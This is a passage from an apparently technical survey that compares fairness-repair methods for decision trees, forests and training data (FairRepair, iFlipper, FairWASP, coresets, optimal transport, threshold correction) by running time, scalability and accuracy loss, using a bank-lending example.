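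Repaired trees can be far larger than optimal ones. In 2011, Kamiran and Calders's resampling produced an Adult tree of unrestricted depth that had 84.3% accuracy and a gap of 3.32 points, and was better on both measures than the optimal tree of depth 3. This comparison is rough because the two experiments prepared the data differently, but Jo and colleagues also found that, at the same level of fairness, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than FairOCT's small trees. In their experiments, ordinary trees for Adult had about 5,100 nodes, whereas a tree of depth 4 has at most 31. FairRepair has handled trees with about 10,000 leaves, as well as forests, which neither FairOCT nor DPF can produce.

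"Optimal" also means something different in each approach. FairOCT and DPF maximise agreement with the labels, while FairRepair limits the number of changes to the old classifier's decisions. If the labels record biased decisions, the most accurate fair tree may not be the best one.

Aghaei and colleagues, Jo and colleagues, and van der Linden and colleagues had no old classifier to preserve, and they do not report how many decisions a new tree would change. The closest evidence is Kanamori's experiment, in which new trees grown by the 2010 method changed more decisions than FADE's edits did. Those trees came from a greedy algorithm, so an optimal tree might change more decisions or fewer.

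The bank could also use these programs to stay close to its old tree, by replacing the labels in the training data with the old tree's decisions. The program would then count each changed decision as an error and find the fair tree of a given depth that changes the fewest. If the old tree has only three or four levels and the program can use all its conditions, the search covers every possible way of flipping its leaves or replacing its conditions, so no such repair could change fewer decisions on the training records. If the old tree has thousands of leaves, a tree with eight or sixteen leaves can't reproduce it closely, and repair is the better way to preserve its decisions.

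## How repair time grows with dataset size

Most published tests of repair methods use fewer than 100,000 records. One can judge whether a method would still be practical with millions of records by working out how much it has to compute and comparing this with measured times.

### What each method has to compute

In this table, n is the number of records, p the number of attributes, d the depth of a tree, L its number of leaves and T the number of trees in a forest. The table omits constant factors and retraining time.

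| Method | Main work | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Count records by group and label | n |
| Massaging, preferential sampling | Train a ranker and sort the records by score | n log n, plus training the ranker |
| Quantile repair | Sort every attribute within each group | p·n log n |
| Calmon and colleagues' random transformation | Solve for a table of probabilities | Up to the square of the number of attribute combinations |
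| FairWASP | Measure the distance between every two records | p·n² |
| iFlipper | Solve a linear programme over similar pairs | Between n² and n³ at worst |
| Capuchin with a MaxSAT solver | Satisfy rules that link pairs of records | Number of rules: up to n² |
| FairDebugger (later FUME) | Unlearn many subsets of the records | Number of subsets × time to unlearn each |
| Leaf flipping, one tree | Count the records at each leaf and rank the leaves | n·d + L log L |
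| Leaf flipping, forest | Keep a vote count for every record | At least T·n·d |
| FairRepair, one tree | Choose a decision for each piece of each path | Number of variables: n plus the number of pieces |
| FADE | Choose conditions and decisions together | Number of variables: about L·n |

A program has to read every record at least once to find out who gets approval, so the growth exponent can't fall much below 1 unless the program works from a sample or stored counts. Sorting, which takes time proportional to n log n, adds little to this growth. Going from 45,000 records to a million multiplies n by 22, n log n by 29 and n² by 494.

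Retraining also takes time. Growing one tree takes time roughly proportional to p·n·d, so a bank that reweighs its records spends much longer retraining than computing the weights. The bank may also have to repair and retrain several times.

For Capuchin, FairRepair and FADE, the last column gives the size of the problem, not the time to solve it. These three use general-purpose constraint solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Two problems of the same size can therefore take very different times to solve, so measurements are a better guide than theory for these methods. Vidal and Ferry list scalability as an important challenge for such solvers, despite decades of progress.

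### Eighteen variants on the same data

Islam and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2022, timing 18 variants of their 13 methods on the Adult dataset. They first varied the number of records from 100 to 31,000, then the number of attributes from 2 to 10. For each variant, they added up the time spent before, during and after training, and subtracted the time taken by ordinary logistic regression. They ran each program on a single core of a laptop with a 2.71 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory.

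Adjusting the classifier's outputs was generally fastest, and extra attributes didn't affect the speed of these methods because they don't use the attributes. Two of the simplest data repairs, Kamiran and Calders's resampling and quantile repair, were about as fast or faster. The slowest data repairs were those based on causal reasoning, including both versions of Capuchin. Islam and colleagues report that the causal repairs were orders of magnitude slower than the simple ones.

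The data repairs generally scaled better with records than with attributes, and for several of them the running time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Calmon and colleagues' transformation was among the worst affected, as expected from the table. With five possible values per attribute, two attributes have 25 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. For methods that build fairness into training, running time instead rose somewhat more steeply with records than with attributes.

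Capuchin's MaxSAT version ran faster as attributes were added. Islam and colleagues explain that it has many more constraints when there are few attributes. This is probably because Capuchin's rules link pairs of records with the same admissible attributes, and each additional attribute can divide the records into smaller sets. For example, 10,000 records contain about 5 million such pairs when split into 10 equal sets, but 45,000 when split into 1,000 equal sets.

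*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) also finds that the solver takes up most of the time. To measure how unfair a database is, the paper uses a weighted MaxSAT solver to find the smallest repair. The solver caused the running time to rise with the number of records. Adding more fairness criteria usually had less effect, except on sparse data, where few records share the same values. For two of the paper's other measures, the time changed sharply when a new criterion grouped people by county instead of age band, since there are many more counties than age bands.

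These results have two limits for a bank. The largest sample had 31,000 records and ten attributes, while German Credit has 20 attributes. The classifier that Islam and colleagues retrained after each data repair was logistic regression, which is quick to train, so a bank with a large random forest would have to add its own, longer training time.

### Methods that compare pairs of records

iFlipper changes labels until similar people have similar outcomes, so the amount of work depends on how many pairs count as similar. Zhang, Tae and colleagues timed it with two definitions of similarity, on a server with Intel Xeon Gold processors:

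| Dataset | Training records | 20 nearest neighbours | Everyone within a set distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 1.74 s | 0.68 s |
| COMPAS | 3,700 | 5.70 s | 8.69 s |
| Adult | 27,133 | 140 s | 685 s |

From COMPAS to Adult, the growth exponent for repair time is 1.6 with nearest neighbours and 2.2 with a set distance. The difference makes sense because ten times as many records means about ten times as many pairs when each record has 20 neighbours, but about a hundred times as many when everyone within a set distance counts.

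Zhang, Tae and colleagues also ran iFlipper on random subsets of a synthetic dataset, to see how the time grows on a single kind of data, and found that it rose quadratically. This agrees with their analysis, in which the worst case is slightly more than n² for the linear programme and n² for each of the other steps. In practice the linear programme takes nearly all the time. In one set of runs on Adult, it averaged 154 seconds, while rounding the labels took half a second and undoing unnecessary flips took 13 seconds.

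The user sets a limit on mismatched labels, but the goal is a consistent retrained model. Zhang, Tae and colleagues suggest finding the right limit by binary search, which halves the range of candidates after each attempt. Ten attempts on Adult with nearest neighbours would take about 23 minutes, plus ten rounds of retraining.

FairWASP replaces n² unknowns with a few multipliers. Xiong and colleagues show that the number of multipliers is at most twice the number of groups times the number of possible labels, and half of those are redundant when there are only two labels. If the groups are men and women and the decision is yes or no, at most four multipliers remain, regardless of the number of records.

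This is why FairWASP took only seconds in the 2023 tests, but the program still has to measure the distance from each record to every other. A million records have a trillion distances, and a computer that measured 100 million per second would need almost three hours. Storing them all at eight bytes each would take 8 terabytes, but FairWASP keeps only four for each record, which take up 32 megabytes.

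### FairRepair on trees and forests

Zhang and colleagues measured FairRepair's running time on random samples of Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. They used a server with a 28-core 2.0 GHz processor and 62 GB of memory. These are the times they reported in 2020:

| Model | Records | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 45,000 | under 5 minutes |
| Forest of 30 trees | 48,842 | up to 30 minutes |
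| Forest of 100 trees | 48,842 | up to 90 minutes |

The single-tree samples ranged from 5,000 to 45,000 records, and repair took longer on larger samples. Zhang and colleagues plot the times for smaller samples but don't give the numbers, so calculating a growth exponent would require reading the times off a graph.

Even an exact exponent would be hard to interpret, because the trees grew along with the data. The tree for 5,000 records had 577 paths and the tree for 45,000 had 5,521, so nine times as many records came with 9.6 times as many paths. Suppose that the time is proportional to nᵃ·Lᵇ, where n is the number of records and L is the number of paths. If L is proportional to n, the experiment measures only the sum a + b. Quadratic growth could then mean that time is proportional to the square of the number of records, or to the number of records times the number of paths. In the second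 case, a bank that limits the size of its trees would see time grow only linearly with the number of records.

A different experiment could separate the two causes. FairRepair doesn't need to repair a tree on the same records that trained it, so one could repair a single tree of, say, 1,000 leaves on 5,000 records, then 45,000, then more. One could then keep the records fixed and vary the tree.

FairRepair also describes the problem to the solver in a way that makes the number of records matter more than it has to. Each piece of a path has one variable for its decision, and each record in that piece has another variable that must equal the first. A tree with 45,000 records therefore gives the solver more than 50,000 variables, most of them copies. For a single tree, the number of records in each piece would be enough to calculate the approval rates.

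The number of records affects repair time more in a forest than in a single tree, because FairRepair has to work out a majority vote for each block of people who follow the same path in every tree. If the trees are large, most blocks may contain only one person. The full Adult dataset then requires up to 1.5 million individual tree votes with 30 trees and 4.9 million with 100. This fits the measured repair times, which rose roughly in proportion to the number of trees.

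The fairness limit and α, which sets how far the repair may be from the smallest possible one, had little effect on repair time. This may be because changing them alters only a few numbers in the conditions, which stay the same length, and because a suitable combination is easy to find among the many small pieces of a large tree. Zhang and colleagues believe that their Python code could be made much faster, which also suggests that the search isn't the only thing taking time.

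This result may not carry over to harder cases. None of the single trees needed a split, so the timings don't include the new solver call that each split requires. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows with the number of records. If the time per call is also proportional to the number of records, the total time is quadratic.

After that, α could matter a great deal, because FairRepair multiplies the limit on changed decisions by α until it finds a solution. In the bank's example, the smallest possible repair changes 48 decisions out of 1,000. FairRepair would try at most five limits before the limit covered all 1,000 decisions if α were 2, but it could try 63 if α were 1.05.

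Repair also takes more work when there are more groups. FairRepair compares every group with every other in both directions, so two groups need two conditions and ten groups need 90. Each piece appears in two of those conditions when there are two groups and in 18 when there are ten. The timing experiments on dataset size used only men and women, so the bank shouldn't expect the same times if it protects sex and race together.

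### Searching for the responsible records

FairDebugger, which looks for the training records behind a forest's bias, has the most detailed published times. Surve and Pradhan measured them in 2024 on a computer with 32 GB of memory:

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Table cells | Statistical parity | Predictive parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 21 | 21,000 | 131 s | 133 s | 141 s |
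| Adult | 45,222 | 10 | 452,220 | 688 s | 616 s | 629 s |
| Stop-Question-Frisk | 72,546 | 16 | 1,160,736 | 5,268 s | 5,330 s | 5,144 s |

Surve and Pradhan measure the size of a dataset by its number of cells, which is records times attributes. For statistical parity, the growth exponent from German Credit to Adult is

k = log(688 / 131) / log(452,220 / 21,000) ≈ 0.5

and from Adult to the police data it is

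k = log(5,268 / 688) / log(1,160,736 / 452,220) ≈ 2.2

The other two fairness measures give almost the same exponents. From the smallest dataset to the largest, excluding Adult, the exponent is 0.9, so repair time grows almost linearly with dataset size.

Surve and Pradhan call the growth on larger datasets "exponential", which would mean that adding the same number of cells always multiplies the time by the same factor. From German Credit to Adult, 431,220 more cells multiplied the time by 5.3. At that rate, the police data would have taken about 10,500 seconds, twice the actual time. Surve and Pradhan may simply have meant "very fast", because in the same passage they also call the growth quadratic and describe the sizes of their three datasets as increasing exponentially.

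They then used synthetic datasets of increasing size and found that repair time began to climb more steeply at around 630,000 cells. They call this curve almost quadratic. A quadratic curve steepens throughout, so a steeper slope at larger sizes isn't evidence of exponential growth. If there is a sudden change at one size, a shortage of memory could also explain it, because the forests that FairDebugger uses store a lot of extra data.

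The number of cells is a poor measure of how much work FairDebugger does. It tests many subsets of the records, and each test takes longer when there are more records to unlearn. The number of subsets depends on how many combinations the attributes can form. Ten attributes can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, while 16 can form 120 pairs and 560 sets of three. Adult has the fewest attributes of the three datasets, and its search may have been quick for that reason rather than because of its number of records.

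A rough calculation supports this. Assume that each test takes time proportional to the number of records, and that the number of tests is proportional to the number of pairs of attributes or sets of three:

| | Records × pairs | Records × sets of three | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit to Adult | 9.7 times | 4.1 times | 5.3 times |
| Adult to Stop-Question-Frisk | 4.3 times | 7.5 times | 7.7 times |

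Assuming that repair time grows linearly with the number of records nearly explains both changes. This does not prove that the growth is linear, since the datasets also differ in how many values each attribute has and in how many subsets the search can rule out early. But it makes the exponent of 2.2 weak evidence of quadratic growth in the number of records. The exponent from Adult to the police data, calculated from records alone, is 4.3, which is even less believable.

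The iFlipper experiments also show that comparing different datasets can mislead. One rival method, which learns a new representation of each person, took 786 seconds on COMPAS and 700 seconds on Adult, which has seven times as many training records. This does not show that the method gets faster as data is added. Isolating the effect of the number of records requires random samples of different sizes from one dataset, with the size of the trees held constant.

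### What a million records might take

The figures below are extrapolations. They start from the largest measured time for each method and assume that growth continues at a constant rate up to a million records, on the same hardware:

| Starting point | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| FairRepair, one tree: 5 minutes at 45,000 records | 1.9 hours | 41 hours |
| FairRepair, 30 trees: 30 minutes at 48,842 | 10 hours | 9 days |
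| FairRepair, 100 trees: 90 minutes at 48,842 | 31 hours | 26 days |
| iFlipper, nearest neighbours: 140 seconds at 27,133 | 1.4 hours | 53 hours |
| iFlipper, set distance: 685 seconds at 27,133 | 7 hours | 11 days |
| FairDebugger, 16 attributes: 5,268 seconds at 72,546 | 20 hours | 12 days |

For iFlipper, the quadratic column is more realistic, at least with a fixed distance. For FairRepair and FairDebugger, the evidence is not enough to tell which column is closer. Linear growth may be too optimistic for FairRepair if the bank lets its trees grow with the data. If the number of paths grew at the rate in Zhang and colleagues' samples, a tree trained on a million records would have more than 120,000 paths. Repair could also take longer than 41 hours, because a solver can slow down abruptly or run out of memory.

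A faster computer would shorten all these times without changing the growth exponent. If a new machine is ten times as fast, a quadratic method can handle only about three times as many records in the same time.

There seem to be no published repair times for edited trees and forests at a million records or more, even from 2025 and 2026. The largest related test of a solver is in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), which looks for the subgroup that a classifier treats most differently, such as older women of a particular race, but does not repair the classifier. On whole datasets of up to about 370,000 records, the solver typically needed a few minutes to find a subgroup that was treated worse than the one a rival method had found. On the largest and hardest dataset, it needed about 1.3 hours. Brophy and Lowd's forests reached 11 million records, but their test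 measured the deletion of single records and did not involve fairness.

Some recent work on repairing training data aims to reduce the computation needed when a dataset has many attributes. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) describe a method with the same goal as Capuchin. They point out that enforcing independence directly, as Capuchin does, takes a lot of computation when a dataset has many attributes with many possible values.

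CausalPre is designed to scale better by approximating the complete table of attributes with many small tables, each covering a few closely related attributes. A complete table of 20 attributes with five values each would have 95 trillion cells. A table of three of those attributes would have only 125, and all 1,140 possible three-attribute tables would have fewer than 150,000 in total. Finding the best sets of attributes is a hard problem, so Zheng and colleagues use a quick approximate method for that step. Filling in the tables only requires counting records, which takes time proportional to n.

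## Ways to repair with less computation

A bank with millions of records can save computing time by repairing on a sample, merging similar records, reusing a repair worked out on a small dataset, or correcting only the classifier's outputs. Each of these shortcuts weakens some of the guarantees of a full repair. Machine unlearning saves time in a different way, by updating a forest instead of retraining it.

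### Repairing on a sample

The bank can repair its tree on a random sample of its records, then check the repaired tree by running all the records through it. The running time of the slow step then depends on the size of the sample, and the check takes a single pass through the data. FairRepair took under five minutes on average for 48,842 records, so a sample of 10,000 should take about a minute if the tree is no larger than the ones in those tests.

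Sampling makes the approval rates uncertain. If a share p of a group gets approval, an estimate from n randomly chosen members has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate. The original trees that Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult predicted a high income for 11.3% of women. For that rate:

| Women in the sample | Standard error | Range of 95% of estimates |
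|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.093 to 0.133 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.107 to 0.119 |

The smallest group therefore determines the sample size. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a simple random sample needs 100,000 records to include 1,000 of its members. If the bank instead draws 1,000 records separately from each of ten groups, it needs only 10,000. It then has to weight each group by its true share of applicants when it counts changed decisions.

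A limit on the ratio of approval rates combines the errors in both rates:

SE of ratio ≈ ratio × √((1 − p₁) / (p₁n₁) + (1 − p₂) / (p₂n₂))

Suppose a repair gives approval rates of 0.32 for women and 0.40 for men in a sample of 400 women and 600 men. The ratio is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.07, so the ratio on the full data could easily be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.022. The bank could then aim for a ratio of 0.85 to be fairly sure of reaching 0.8, which would take about eight extra approvals per 1,000 applicants. The real error may be somewhat larger, because a solver tends to select paths whose counts in the sample happen to make a flip look useful.

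The check on the full data can restore both of FairRepair's guarantees for those records. FairRepair's lower bound on the number of changed decisions depends only on the groups' sizes and approval rates, which the bank can count in one pass. If the repaired tree meets the fairness limit on all the records and changes at most α times as many decisions as the lower bound, it is within a factor α of the best possible repair, even though the solver worked on a sample. If the tree fails either test, the bank can try a larger sample or a stricter limit.

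Sampling works better for small trees than for large ones. The largest of Zhang and colleagues' census trees had 5,521 paths, so a sample of 10,000 records would average fewer than two per path. Many paths would have none, so the bank could not estimate how many people it would affect by flipping those paths.

The bank can also use samples to test a fast method, such as ranking leaves by ratio, by solving a small problem exactly and seeing how close the method comes to the best answer. Vidal and Ferry suggest this test for heuristics in general.

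### Merging records that the model can't tell apart

For a single tree, the bank can replace its records with counts of the men and women on each path. The 5,521-path tree needs at most 11,042 counts, whether they come from 45,000 records or 45 million. The solver works with the same totals, so every guarantee still holds. The bank has to go back to the records only if the solver has to split a path. For equal opportunity, the bank also has to count each label separately, which doubles the number of counts.

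Methods that choose new conditions can't use these counts, but they can merge identical records. The version of COMPAS with nine yes-or-no attributes has 512 possible combinations of attributes. With two labels and two groups, that makes at most 2,048 different kinds of record, so merging would shrink the 6,172 records by at least two thirds. FairOCT uses several variables per record at each node, and the number of these variables would fall by the same proportion. Merging saves little when the data include exact incomes or ages, or when a forest's trees are so large that hardly any two people follow the same paths in all of them.

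### Replacing similar records with a coreset

If few records are identical, the bank can merge similar ones into a coreset, a small set of weighted points used in place of a larger dataset. Claici, Genevay and Solomon (2018), in *Wasserstein Measure Coresets*, describe how to build one from a stream of records without storing them all.

Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, add a fairness condition. The user chooses the number of representatives, m, and the program gives them sexes and labels in roughly the original proportions. It then alternates between two steps:

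1. Assign each original record to a representative so that the total distance is as small as possible, while each group's weighted label rates stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of the target rates. An adapted version of FairWASP does this.
2. Move each representative to the average or median of the records assigned to it.

The program stops when the representatives no longer move. Without the fairness condition, this procedure is essentially k-means or k-medians, two standard clustering methods. The program compares each record with m representatives instead of every other record. For a million records and 250 representatives, it computes 250 million distances per round, compared with a trillion for FairWASP.

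Xiong and colleagues measured these times on synthetic data with 250 representatives and 25 attributes, using a 2.5 GHz server processor:

| Records | Time |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 seconds |
| 48,500 | 5 minutes |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| 250,000 | 1.1 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 13.6 hours |

From 100,000 to a million records, the time grows 49-fold, a growth exponent of log(49) / log(10) ≈ 1.7, although they call the growth near-linear. Each round takes time roughly proportional to the number of records, and larger datasets also need more rounds. Capping the number of rounds, as k-means software usually does, would save time but give a less accurate coreset.

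Building the coreset for about 48,500 records takes as long as repairing a whole tree with FairRepair, although the two were timed on different hardware. A coreset is therefore worth building only if the bank will train many models on it or use a much slower method afterwards. FairOCT is one candidate for the slower method, since Jo and colleagues had to cut the Adult dataset to 2,700 records to use it.

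In tests on Adult, the coresets were 0.5% to 2% the size of the original data. With ε = 0.05, a neural network trained on a coreset had an approval gap of 0.07 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. A network trained on a random sample had a gap of 0.12 and an area of 0.71. A network trained on the random sample after one of Kamiran and Calders's data repairs had a gap of 0.04 and an area of 0.68.

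These results are weak evidence for coresets. The area under the curve had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 between runs, and some networks made the same prediction for everyone. A network trained on the full training set scored only 0.66, so the training probably went badly.

The fairness limit applies to the labels in the coreset, not to the decisions of a model trained on it. Xiong and colleagues leave open how the two are connected. As with FairWASP, a small Wasserstein distance limits how much a smooth model's average output can change, but it does not limit this change for a decision tree.

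### Learning a repair on a small dataset and applying it to an archive

Many organisations have large archives and only a small dataset that records sex or race. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, learn a repair from the small dataset, which they call research data, and then apply it to the archive. They accept differences that arise through an unprotected attribute such as education, so they repair each level of education separately. For each remaining attribute, the program

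1. lays a grid of evenly spaced values over the attribute's range and estimates how men and women are distributed on it,
2. finds the distribution midway between the two, and
3. calculates a transport plan for each sex, which is a table with the probability of moving from each grid value to each other one.

To repair an archive record, the program rounds the value at random to one of the two nearest grid points and draws a new value from that point's row of the table.

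With q grid points, calculating a plan takes time proportional to q³ log q, regardless of the size of the archive. Using 250 grid points instead of 2,500 individual records makes this step more than 1,000 times as fast. Repairing the archive then takes time proportional to its size. But because the method handles one attribute at a time, the bank could get much the same plan by sorting, as in quantile repair, and apply the stored formula to new records.

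The experiments are more useful as evidence that a repair learned on some records works on others. Langbridge and colleagues used 10,000 Adult records as research data and 35,222 as the archive. Their measure of dependence is zero when men and women with the same level of education have the same distribution:

| Attribute | Records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Research | 1.108 | 0.339 |
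| Age | Archive | 0.546 | 0.310 |
| Hours worked | Research | 2.700 | 0.532 |
| Hours worked | Archive | 1.311 | 0.367 |

The dependence of age on sex fell by 43% in the archive and 69% in the research data. The dependence of hours on sex fell by 72% in the archive and 80% in the research data. These figures describe the attributes and do not directly measure a classifier's approval gap.

The main limitation is that the program also needs the sex of each person in the archive, because men and women have different plans. Langbridge and colleagues assume that the archive records it or that someone can estimate it accurately. A wrong estimate can do harm. In the earlier example of quantile repair, the repair should raise a woman's income from 48 to 56, but if the bank mistook her for a man, it would lower her income to about 41 and she would miss the cutoff of 50. Langbridge and colleagues also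 assume that the archive comes from the same population as the research data.

Small groups are a problem here too, because a plan based on a few dozen people is unreliable. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, keep collecting research data for each group until another record hardly changes the estimated distribution. On Adult records not used to design the repair, this removed 86% of the dependence for age, 79% for capital gains and 70% for capital losses. The method still requires knowing the sex of every person in the archive. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) describes another variant that uses a smooth interpolating function.

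Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, do without individual protected attributes. They use one plan for everybody and take the distributions for men and women from an outside source such as a census. Let tᵢⱼ be the probability that value i becomes value j, and let Dᵢ be the share of women with value i minus the share of men. The repaired distributions match if

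Σᵢ tᵢⱼDᵢ = 0 for every new value j

This repair can destroy a lot of information. Suppose an attribute is either high or low, and it is high for a third of women and two thirds of men. The only solution gives everybody the same chance of a high value regardless of their original value, which makes the attribute useless. An attribute with more values leaves more room to preserve information, but the plan still mixes people whose original values differed.

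Zhou and Mareček therefore also allow a partial repair, in which each sum can differ from zero by up to a limit Θⱼ. A classifier that uses only the repaired attribute then has an approval gap of at most half the total of these limits. For 20 values with a limit of 0.01 each, the gap is at most 0.10. This bound holds only if the bank's applicants are a representative sample of the outside population, which is doubtful because people choose whether to apply for a loan. Zhou and Mareček calculated the group distributions from the labelled test data, so they didn't test what happens when the outside figures are slightly wrong.

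### Correcting only the outputs

The bank can also leave its data and classifier unchanged and set a separate score threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would lower the women's threshold until 48 more women qualified. This changes 4.8% of decisions, which is the minimum FairRepair calculates, and needs no constraint solver.

In a random forest, the score can be the number of trees that vote for approval. A forest of 30 trees has 31 possible scores, so the bank needs only 62 counts to choose thresholds for men and women. To hit the target exactly, it may have to choose at random among applicants with the same score.

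If the classifier gives only a yes or no, equalized odds requires a small linear programme. For each group, let a be the probability that an approval stands and b the probability that a rejection becomes an approval. The new rates are

new TPR = a · TPR + b · (1 − TPR)

new FPR = a · FPR + b · (1 − FPR)

The programme picks the values of a and b that make both rates equal across groups with the fewest expected errors. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.60 for both sexes, but the false positive rate is 0.10 for men and 0.20 for women. If the bank leaves the women's decisions alone, it needs a = 0.92 and b = 0.12 for men. It would randomly cancel 8% of the men's approvals and approve 12% of the rejected men, which makes the decisions for men worse by raising their false positive rate to 0.20, the same as for women.

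The programme has two unknowns per group, so ten groups need 20. It uses only the rates, which can be counted in one pass over the records, so its size is the same for a billion records as for a thousand. If the counts are accurate, the rates are equal on average in the population. But each rate comes from only part of a group, such as the women who would repay, so the sampling errors are larger than for approval rates.

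Islam and colleagues found that output corrections were less affected by errors in the training data than other repairs, and worked similarly with five types of classifier. They attribute these methods' speed to their simplicity, which also leaves less room to balance fairness against accuracy. Applying group thresholds also means using each applicant's sex at the time of the decision, which carries the same legal risks as a tree that splits on sex.

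Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, present a method called LinearPost that can work without the protected attribute at decision time. It uses an estimate of each person's group instead. For statistical parity between men and women, the rule takes the form

approve if r > t − w·q

where r is the estimated probability of repayment and q the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman. With t = 0.55 and w = 0.20, someone who is 90% likely to be a woman needs a repayment probability above 0.37, and someone who is 10% likely to be one needs more than 0.53.

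A linear programme supplies t and w. The bank could keep it small by rounding r and q to 100 levels each, which sorts its applicants into at most 10,000 cells. Cell k has nₖ people, and the programme chooses the share xₖ of them to approve:

maximise Σ nₖxₖ(2rₖ − 1), subject to |Σ nₖxₖ(qₖ/W − (1 − qₖ)/M)| ≤ θ

where W and M are the estimated numbers of women and men and θ is the largest gap allowed. More records raise the counts nₖ but not the number of cells. The bank gives up a little precision through rounding, and could instead use a fixed-size sample.

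Xian and Zhao prove that the corrected classifier is the most accurate fair one if the estimates are perfect. If they aren't, it may lose accuracy, but it is still fair if the estimates of group membership are multicalibrated, meaning correct on average within each of many overlapping sets of people. This condition is easier to meet than that of the archive repair, which requires guessing each person's sex correctly, but the bank needs some records with known sexes to check it.

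The computation increases with the number of groups, outcomes and fairness conditions. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies LinearPost to the predictions of closed language models. On a dataset of biographies, it saves computation by equalising only true positive rates instead of enforcing full equalized odds. Most of the unfairness in that dataset came from differences in true positive rates, but the shortcut gives no guarantee about false positive rates.

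## Accuracy lost to repair, and whether the repair holds on new data

Zhang and colleagues conclude that FairRepair preserves accuracy. Before repair, their decision trees for Adult agreed with the labels on 96.3% of records. After repair to a required ratio of 0.95, accuracy was 94.8% with race as the protected attribute and 90.5% with sex. On German Credit, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.3% when the protected attribute was sex and marital status, and to 91.7% when it was foreign-worker status.

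These figures are too high to describe new applicants. On separate test records, Kamiran and Calders's decision tree for Adult was 86.05% accurate, and Abebe and colleagues' forest about 85%. Zhang and colleagues trained each tree on 80% of a dataset and used the same dataset for the repair. A tree with thousands of paths can fit almost all its training records. If their trees were right about every one of them, an overall accuracy of 96.3% leaves 81.5% for the remaining fifth:

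0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 81.5% = 96.3%

The same calculation gives 69.5% for German Credit, where labelling everyone a good risk would be correct 70% of the time. Both results are typical of trees grown without a size limit, so the published figures were probably measured on the whole dataset, most of which was used to train the trees.

The size of the loss supports the same conclusion. FairRepair cut the gap between men and women by 18.1 points, from 19.7 to 1.6. Women are about a third of the Adult dataset, so by Kamiran and Calders's theorem on the smallest possible loss, a perfect classifier would lose 18.1 / 3 = 6.0 points of accuracy. The trees lost 5.8, so nearly every decision that FairRepair changed must have been correct on these records. Among new applicants, more of the original decisions would be wrong, so changing them might reduce accuracy less, but accuracy would start from about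 81% instead of 96%.

### Comparing a repair with random changes

A loss of accuracy is easier to judge against what a crude repair would cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, use a test from 2021 called Fairea. It replaces a random share q of the original classifier's decisions with the commoner outcome. If A is the original accuracy, G the original gap and m the share of records with the commoner outcome, then on average

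accuracy = (1 − q)A + qm

gap = (1 − q)G

In Adult the commoner outcome is a low income, and m is 75.2%. Replacing every decision would close the gap completely and still leave an accuracy of 75.2%. A useful repair should do better than random replacement that narrows the gap by the same amount. Here the formula is applied to three of the repairs for sex on Adult:

| Repair | Gap, in points | Accuracy | Accuracy with random replacement |
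|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential sampling, decision tree | 16.5 → 3.3 | 86% → 84% | 77% |
| Leaf flipping, random forest | 20 → 5 | 85% → 83% | 78% |
| Fair-SMOTE, random forest | 17 → 10 | 83% → 78% | 80% |
| Fair-SMOTE, logistic regression | 21 → 3 | 83% → 73% | 76% |

Preferential sampling and leaf flipping are much more accurate than random replacement. Fair-SMOTE is less accurate than random replacement but finds many more of the high earners, which random replacement can never do because it only changes decisions to "low income". A bank that cares more about missing good customers than about bad loans might still prefer Fair-SMOTE.

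### Two broad comparisons

Chen and colleagues applied 17 methods to eight tasks from five datasets. The methods included reweighing, quantile repair, Calmon and colleagues' random transformation, Fair-SMOTE and several output corrections, but none that edits a decision tree. They used seven types of classifier, which made 938 combinations, and ran each combination 50 times, training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the other 30%.

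The study used 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness. Averaged over these measures, performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, and in 42% of cases the fall was large compared with the variation between runs. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, but fairness and performance both got worse in 25%. Even the most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

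These percentages count cases, so they don't show how many points of accuracy a typical repair loses. They also average over good and bad methods, so an owner who tries several and keeps the best should do better than the average suggests.

Output corrections lost an extra 2 to 5% of accuracy in tests by Islam and colleagues, who think this is because these corrections can't use the applicants' other attributes.

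They also found that the loss of accuracy depends on how far the original classifier is from the fairness goal. Logistic regression on Adult had similar error rates for men and women but very different approval rates. Methods aiming for statistical parity therefore lost much more accuracy there than most methods aiming for equalized odds.

Every method that Islam and colleagues tested improved the measure it targeted. The 46% that Chen and colleagues report is probably lower because they scored every method on all four fairness measures, including those it was not meant to improve.

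### Repairs that cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which help is scarce:

- a Kansas county that could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail
- housing inspectors in San Jose, who could not visit all 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year
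- El Salvador's education ministry, looking for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out
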